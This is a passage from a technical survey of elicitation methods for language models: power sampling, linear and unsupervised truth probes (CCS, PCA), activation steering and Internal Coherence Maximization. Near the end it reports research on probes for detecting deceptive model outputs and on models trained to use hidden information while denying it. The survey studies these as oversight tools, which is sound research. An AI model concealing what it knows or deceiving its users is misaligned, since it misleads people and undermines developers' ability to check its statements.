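The HumanEval baselines look doubtful too. When Azizi and colleagues repeated the test, Phi-3.5-mini scored 51.8% with ordinary sampling, 65.9% at low temperature and 62.8% with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, so the sampler had no advantage over low temperature. In the original table, the two Qwen models have the same baseline as each other on HumanEval, and also on GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on HumanEval without sharpening in the repeat, nearly double its original baseline. Some of the reported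 gain in coding probably comes from how the software prompted the models or extracted their code.

AlpacaEval is the only one of the four benchmarks without checkable answers, which makes it the most relevant to preference training. Power sampling beat GRPO there by 0.5 to 1.0 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how power sampling would do against a model trained on human preferences.

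Power sampling's answers remained more varied than GRPO's. With more attempts per problem, the share of MATH-500 problems that GRPO solved at least once levelled off, while power sampling's share kept rising until it matched the base model's. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to each of 100 problems and measured how often answers repeated. The repetition rate was 83.3% for GRPO, 62.5% for their own power sampler and 58.3% for low-temperature sampling.

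### Cheaper samplers and larger models

Ji and colleagues showed that the power distribution equals low-temperature sampling with a correction for what each token leads to. The weight of a next token v is

p(v)^α · ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ p(continuation | v)^α

In the four-answer example, "a" has one certain continuation, so ζ(a) = 1² = 1. After "b" the model has three equally likely options, so ζ(b) = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.16 and 0.36 by these factors gives 0.16 and 0.12, the weights of the power distribution.

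Their sampler estimates ζ by generating eight short continuations for each of eight candidates, then chooses among the candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original algorithm. A majority vote over 16 answers from the same model scored 78.9%, slightly above GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, below the 70.8% from power sampling.

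Azizi and colleagues have the model generate 64 drafts in parallel at a temperature of 1/α. After each token, they multiply a draft's weight by Σ p(v)^α, summed over all possible next tokens v. With α = 4, this factor is about 0.66 when the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.125 when it gives each 0.5, so drafts with many uncertain points lose more weight. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops others. It took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH-500 and matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons. It saves time more than computation, since the hardware must still process 64 drafts.

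Others have kept Metropolis–Hastings and tried to waste fewer steps. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, resample near positions where the next token is uncertain, because resampling elsewhere mostly produces the same text again. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) adds a second chain at a lower power, which moves more freely, and allows the two chains to swap texts. *PreSTO* (2026) speeds up the algorithm by generating continuations before they are needed.

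The gains hold on a somewhat larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500, Ji and colleagues report 57.7% with ordinary sampling, 68.2% at low temperature and 74.8% with their sampler. When they tried a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B already trained with GRPO, the score rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%. One would expect such a small gain if reinforcement learning had already done most of the sharpening.

### How much the exact target matters

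Talwar and colleagues question whether these samplers succeed because they approximate the power distribution. They found that as α rises, the Metropolis–Hastings chains get stuck and accept almost only likelier text. In one run of Power-SMC, the 64 final drafts had only six distinct openings among them. The samplers seemed to be searching for likely text, largely regardless of the value of α.

To test this, they replaced Power-SMC's weights with a crude rule that writes 16 drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this rule, 70.6% with Power-SMC, and 63.1% with low-temperature sampling alone. The rule also came within a point of Power-SMC on the other two models. On GPQA it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC, but with 198 questions such differences are hard to distinguish from noise.

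Fine-tuning models directly towards the power distribution, with log-likelihood as the reward, gave results that varied by model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method the paper tested on that model. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6% on MATH-500, below its 46.6% with Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into answers that were far too short.

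Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. An ordinary sampler still writes plenty of long answers because there are so many of them. Raising each answer's probability to a power separately removes most of that advantage, as it did for the answers starting with "b", so the sharpened distribution favors short answers. Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers avoid this problem because they never get close to their target distribution. Karan and Du's samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model's.

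The fine-tuned model also only approximates the power distribution, so the training method may have contributed to the collapse. But if the theory were right, a closer match to that distribution should have helped the base model most, because it had not yet been sharpened. The evidence better supports the looser claim that selecting likely text as the model writes improves its answers. With mild sharpening (α = 1.5), the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also solved more MATH-500 problems at least once over many attempts than before fine-tuning, a benefit that stronger sharpening lacked. This suggests that some of its correct solutions had been too rare to show up.

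### Harder problems

The original results came from a benchmark on which small models already do fairly well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler on newer base models and on AIME competition problems. They compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token:

| Benchmark and base model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After RLVR |
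|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3 4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3 8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling added about 2.5 points to a baseline that was already somewhat sharpened, and remained about 11 points behind reinforcement learning. It did not consistently improve AIME results. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text can end up selecting it.

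Power sampling also did not widen the range of problems the 4-billion-parameter model could solve. With eight attempts at each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, the model solved 400 at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems, raising accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%, much as chain-of-thought decoding improves a model's performance by changing how its answer begins. Using the base model's own top choice at the later points of disagreement brought accuracy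 only to 14.7%.

The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but its own probabilities did not identify the few choices that mattered, which reinforcement learning had found using a checker. For these problems, at least, sharpening alone cannot replace an outside signal of correctness.

### Likely answers and correct ones

Even when sharpening improves individual answers, it can make a vote among them worse. Suppose that "ab" in the earlier example is a wrong answer and that "ba", "bb" and "bc" are three ways of reaching the right answer. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a vote over many samples will select it. The power distribution with α = 2 gives the right answer only 43% of the time, so the vote will select the wrong answer.

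Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured this effect with three models on three benchmarks. They drew eight answers to each problem and compared an equal vote with one weighted to imitate the power distribution at α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score on olympiad mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. A single answer from the same model, taken without a vote, scored 21.5%, so favouring likely text was worse on these problems than not selecting at all. Weighting answers by their likelihood rank, with a cap on the bonus for the top ones, removed nearly all of the loss.

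Mathematics may be a favourable case for sharpening, because flawed reasoning can take many forms and correct solutions often resemble one another. But on some questions the most likely answer can be a common misconception. If a model repeats the misconception in 60% of its answers and corrects it in 40%, using a single wording for each, sharpening with α = 4 raises the share of wrong answers to 84%. Sharpening can amplify prejudices, flattery and anything else that people write often in the same way. Preference training can counteract these tendencies because its reward comes from outside the model.

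Ji and colleagues warn that their method could sharpen a base model's biases and hazardous knowledge as effectively as its mathematical ability, and they recommend using it only on models that have had rigorous safety filtering or instruction tuning. Power sampling would then supplement alignment training, since a developer who followed this advice would still need another way to decide how the model should behave.

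## Reading answers from internal activations

Even when a model's most likely answer is a misconception, the model may have learned information that shows the answer is wrong. Probing searches for this information in the model's activations instead of relying on its written answer.

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe treats the activations at one point in the network as a list of numbers x and computes

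p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product θ·x multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that a statement is true. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and b = 0, the total is 1.5 and the probe outputs 0.82. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and moving along it raises the output. Logistic regression finds the weights from labelled examples, without changing the language model.

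In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, with several true and false answers to each. Many of the probes did no better than chance at telling true answers from false ones, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and that of the model's own answers. The comparison favours the probes, because classifying a finished answer is easier than writing one.

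A probe's success shows that a weighted sum can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. The probe may also have found something other than the intended information. If most false statements in a dataset contained "not", a probe could separate them from the true ones by detecting that word. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the answers change.

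### Contrast-Consistent Search

Logistic regression needs correct labels, so it is no help with questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

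CCS starts by writing each question in two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recording the model's activations at the last token of each. The activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

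Suppose that, along one direction, ending in "Yes" contributes 5 and ending in "No" contributes −5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The cat question then gives 6 for "Yes" and −6 for "No", and the question "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" gives 4 for "Yes" and −4 for "No". The averages are 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No". Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the cat question and −1 and 1 for the arithmetic question, so the values now depend only on whether the answer is true.

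A linear probe turns these values into a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of them should be close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
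|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both terms are necessary, because a probe that always output 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, and one that always output 0 would have no confidence loss. To answer a new question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which counts as "yes".

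The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. CCS therefore separates the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both assignments against the test labels and kept the better one, so the reported accuracy could never fall below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "yes" group without labels. In practice, a few questions with known answers would probably be enough.

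A simpler variant uses principal component analysis (PCA). For each question, it subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Questions on one side of zero get one answer and the rest get the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why this resembles CCS. If X and Y are the positions of the two versions along a direction, each with an average of zero, then

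Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The variance is large when both positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence, and have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Both methods therefore tend to find the most salient contrast between the two versions, whether or not that contrast is between true and false.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including sentiment classification, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the PCA variant 70.1%. Zero-shot prompting averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% when the team adjusted the threshold so that the model gave each answer equally often. Logistic regression with correct labels averaged 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Its accuracy had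 a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted zero-shot method.

In another test, the team put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the zero-shot accuracy of the UnifiedQA model from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover the truth when the model's output was wrong. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have lowered its accuracy.

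The models date from 2019 to 2021, so a four-point gain over prompting is weak evidence of how much CCS would add to current ones. Researchers have since compared CCS with fine-tuning on labels that a model generates itself.

### When the probe finds something else

The case for CCS rested on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters.

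A second proof shows that an existing probe can be modified to follow any such property without changing its loss. The proof replaces both outputs p with 1 − p wherever the probe's answer differs from the property. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so their sum is still 0.1 away from 1. The original confidence term favours low probabilities and would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, so the proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

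These proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The probes had classified film reviews well as positive or negative, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The PCA probe had learned to detect which word came last. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the word with 100% accuracy.

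In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented her beliefs, because they could have produced the same results by detecting only whether the word Alice used matched the last word of the text.

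In another experiment, the prompt showed examples of Alice's answers but stated no opinion about the text to be classified. Alice classified topics correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. PCA was less affected.

The prompt's wording affected the probes even when it didn't include a character's opinion. On TruthfulQA, telling the model to read questions literally and avoid myths made the probes more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for the model's knowledge should not depend on such an instruction. This requirement may be too strict, because a model might not assess whether a statement is true unless the prompt makes its truth relevant. Burns and colleagues had already listed the model making this assessment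 as a condition for CCS to work.

Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers, but they were hard to pick out without labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to persist even if researchers add more consistency rules, because representing what various people believe can help a model predict text, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

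### Removing distractions or using easy labels

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word appears in both versions of a question and might be expected to cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest this happens because models also represent combinations of features. One direction might have a value of 1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The "Yes" and "No" versions of a "Banana" question then have values of 1 and −1, and those of a "Shed" question have values of −1 and 1, which is the same pattern that truth produced in the earlier example. The average over all the "Yes" versions is zero, so subtracting it leaves these values unchanged.

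The proposed remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the activations of the two versions of each question. This should cancel the effect of truth but keep what the versions share, such as the added word. A clustering algorithm then uses these averages to group similar questions, and the method normalises each group separately by subtracting the group's average. In the "Banana" group, every "Yes" version has a value of 1, so the subtraction leaves zero. The differences due to truth remain because each group contains questions with both answers.

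On Mistral 7B, accuracy in classifying the film reviews changed as follows (in per cent):

| Added text | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering did not make the probes less sensitive to instructions about literal truth. On a dataset of common claims, PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with the instruction, whether or not it used clustering. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character would know. But they failed to reproduce the experiment about companies on three other models, where ordinary CCS remained accurate. The evidence that probes pick up unstated opinions is therefore weaker than the evidence that they pick up conspicuous text.

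One can also train a supervised probe on simple facts that anyone can check and hope that it works on harder questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite work by Bao and colleagues in which truth probes carried over from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions. In Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues' own stress tests, however, neither supervised nor unsupervised probes were reliable. This approach still uses human labels, but people label easy facts rather than judge which answer is better.

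### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes could recover the truth when training had made a model's answers wrong. They fine-tuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets. The training labels were correct for prompts containing the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error for prompts containing "Bob". For addition problems, for instance, Bob's label was "true" only when the first digit of the stated sum was one too high.

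The team then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe that does well on Alice's prompts could have learned to recognise either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two usually agree. They differ on Bob's prompts, so the probe's results there show which one it learned.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

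share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on the activations of both versions of a question, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

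Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output. A developer who could not check the model's answers would have to choose a layer without seeing which one worked best on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance, measured on the kind of data it was trained on, is at least 95% of the best layer's. The results above follow this rule.

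CCS and PCA each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples. When trained on all the examples, including those people would find hard to label, CCS recovered only 15% and PCA 36%, which removed the main benefit of not needing labels. CCS also depended more on uniform wording. When the team varied the prompt templates for Mistral 7B, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's share fell from 87% to 83%. In their favour, the unsupervised probes rarely tracked the model's false output.

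These models are a fairly mild test, because the same fine-tuning that taught them Bob's errors also taught them to give correct answers for Alice. This may have made the truth easier to find than in a model that learned only to produce convincing errors. Training all the weights instead of a small adapter lowered the share that the best probe recovered from 76% to 69% on the models the team compared.

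### Shifting activations to change answers

A direction that separates true statements from false ones can also be a way to change what a model writes. In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues chose the attention heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted their activations as the model generated each token:

x′ = x + α·s·θ

Here θ is the direction scaled to length 1, s is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. If s is 0.1 and α is 15, the activation moves by 1.5. The shift is the same for every token, so it adds almost no computation, and developers can build it into the model's parameters. Li and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for true and false answers as the direction.

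On TruthfulQA, they measured the share of true answers and also multiplied it by the share of informative ones, because a model that always said "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. All scores are percentages:

| Model and method | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 |
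| With intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| With few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| With few-shot prompting and intervention | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca with intervention | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| Vicuna with intervention | 88.6 | 74.0 |

The intervention roughly doubled Alpaca's scores. For the LLaMA base model, a few examples in the prompt worked at least as well as the intervention, and adding the intervention to them brought only a small gain. The gains are not directly comparable across models, because the LLaMA comparison used 5% of the questions to find the directions, while the Alpaca and Vicuna results used far more.

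The intervention also had side effects. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. Its prediction loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it gave the actual next token about half its previous probability on average. Li and colleagues found that stronger interventions also made LLaMA decline to answer more often. LLaMA's accuracy on three other question sets rose by between 1.5 and 4.7 points without retuning, so the directions were useful beyond TruthfulQA.

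Li and colleagues also used the combined score to compare directions. LLaMA's baseline score was 30.5%. A random direction raised it to 31.2%, the CCS direction to 33.4%, the probe's own weights to 34.8% and the difference between averages to 42.3%. Mallen and colleagues also found that the difference between averages affected their models' outputs much more than the directions from logistic regression did. So the direction that best separates true from false may not be one that the model uses when it answers.

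The same technique can change other behaviours. A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't. Adding the vector to the model's activations during generation should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector should make the behaviour rarer.

Such vectors have proved unreliable in recent tests. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. No type of prompt was clearly best, although the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) evaluates steering on 36 datasets about the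 behaviour and personality of AI assistants and finds that different prompt types tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour being steered than on how researchers write the prompts.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs by (1, 0.2) and another by (1, −0.2), their average of (1, 0) represents both well. If they differ by (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average of (0.5, 0.5) represents neither well. A developer can check how well the differences align before using a vector, but some behaviours may have no single direction. As with best-of-n sampling, human judgement is still needed, because people have to choose the behaviour and supply the examples.

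### Probes for deception

A reliable probe for deception would let developers check a model's statements without knowing the truth themselves. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and exceeded 90% on versions fine-tuned for reasoning.

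They then looked for further directions by removing each one they found from the activations and training a new probe on what remained. This gave about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. So many directions may make the information hard to hide, but they also make it harder to tell whether a given direction reflects deception itself or the style of the deceptive examples. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show how well such probes would work on the largest systems.

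Access to activations may not always be an advantage. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They then compared techniques that use a model's internals with ones that need only its text. Writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue worked best in every setting, and it requires no probe.

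## Fine-tuning a model on labels it generates itself

CCS looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers, but many properties other than truth meet that requirement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) adds the requirement that labels on different questions help predict one another. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that meet both requirements according to a base model. It then fine-tunes that model on those labels, without using externally supplied correct answers at any stage.

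### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims that are true or false. One claim might be that a certain solution to a maths problem is correct, and another that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. If D is a set of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, ICM tries to maximise

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, the software puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt as examples, then records the log probability that the model gives to the claim's current label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities, and it is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the examples.

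I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one question as true, or labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The formula sums over ordered pairs, so each contradiction counts twice. The number α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues started with 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

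1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. That leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, but some invented ones show how the score works with α = 50:

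| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.10 | 0 | −460.5 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −14.3 |

The third labelling scores badly because a model given examples that rate honesty above lying assigns low probability to a label that rates hacked tests above correct code. The second is consistent but reverses the meaning of "harmless". CCS could not have distinguished the first labelling from the second, since it finds two groups without identifying which one is true. ICM can, because the prompt contains the words "harmless" and "true", which the model already associates with some answers more than others.

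The last labelling has the highest score despite containing two contradictions. A model given only examples labelled "true" will confidently predict another "true". With α = 50, a contradiction lowers the score only as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.50 to 0.48. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

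### Searching for the best labels

Two thousand claims have 2^2000 possible labellings, far too many to compare. ICM instead borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so that it does not get stuck, and fewer of them later. It works as follows:

1. Pick eight claims at random, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label. Unlabelled claims that could contradict a labelled one get about 100 times the usual weight.
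3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and choose the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If the score has dropped by d, keep the new set with probability exp(−d/T).
6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

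At step n, the temperature is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), so a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

The repair step allows a new label to overturn an old one. Suppose the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labelled true, and the search picks "5 + 5 = 10". It compares labelling the new claim false with labelling it true and changing "5 + 5 = 8" to false. The second option fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the search adopts it and corrects the earlier mistake.

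With no starting labels, the model had too little context to infer the task and performed close to chance. When every claim started with a random or zero-shot label, the search often got stuck in a poor solution. Starting with eight labels was a compromise. On TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately when all eight were wrong.

### Results against human and reference labels

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. The models had to judge whether maths solutions were correct (GSM8K), whether answers to misleading questions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts was more likely to have a male author. For the first three tasks, ICM labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training claims. The table gives accuracy on separate test claims, in per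 cent:

| Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | not reported |

On the three tasks with golden labels, ICM scored within about a point of the golden-label results. It beat CCS by 10 to 28 points, even though the CCS scores use the best layer and the better of the two possible answer assignments, choices that require labels. The base models scored 48% to 60% on the first three tasks when prompted without examples.

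In the Alpaca experiment, each human training label came from one crowd worker, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted a group's preference slightly better than training on individual workers' choices did. This is useful because individual labels are noisy and cost money, but it does not show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do, since people's votes defined the correct answers.

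Predicting an author's gender is a better example of a task where people are poor supervisors. Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for ICM. They were right only 53.8% of the time on the 48 pairs they labelled as training examples, and prompting the model with those labels failed to elicit its ability. Wen and colleagues could check the model's answers because the writers had reported their own gender, but developers could not do this on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

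ICM also beat Meta's chat models by a wide margin. But Wen and colleagues compared fine-tuned classifiers with chat models that were given no examples and, as far as the researchers knew, had not been trained directly on these tasks.

The results were close enough to those with golden labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiments on several datasets, ran the algorithm on a file with the labels removed, and had a co-author use separate code to replicate the findings on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model.

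They also tested whether the models were simply insensitive to wrong labels by randomly corrupting golden labels until these were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Llama models still did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with the corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors may follow a rule that the model can apply to new cases, unlike random errors. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels is. But by the same reasoning, a model could readily learn a mistaken rule that fits its understanding of the task.

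Removing the consistency rules hurt performance little on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to ICM's performance and that the rules mainly prevent such failures. ICM works only for concepts that are salient to the base model, so it could not discover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

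### Training a chat assistant

Wen and colleagues then used self-generated labels in place of the human comparisons in RLHF. They had the Claude 4 Sonnet base model label 5,000 pairs of responses according to the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They fine-tuned the same base model on these labels to make a reward model, and trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction following.

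The two assistants scored about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned 2.5 times as fast on two sets of chat prompts. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and code, where right and wrong are clearer.

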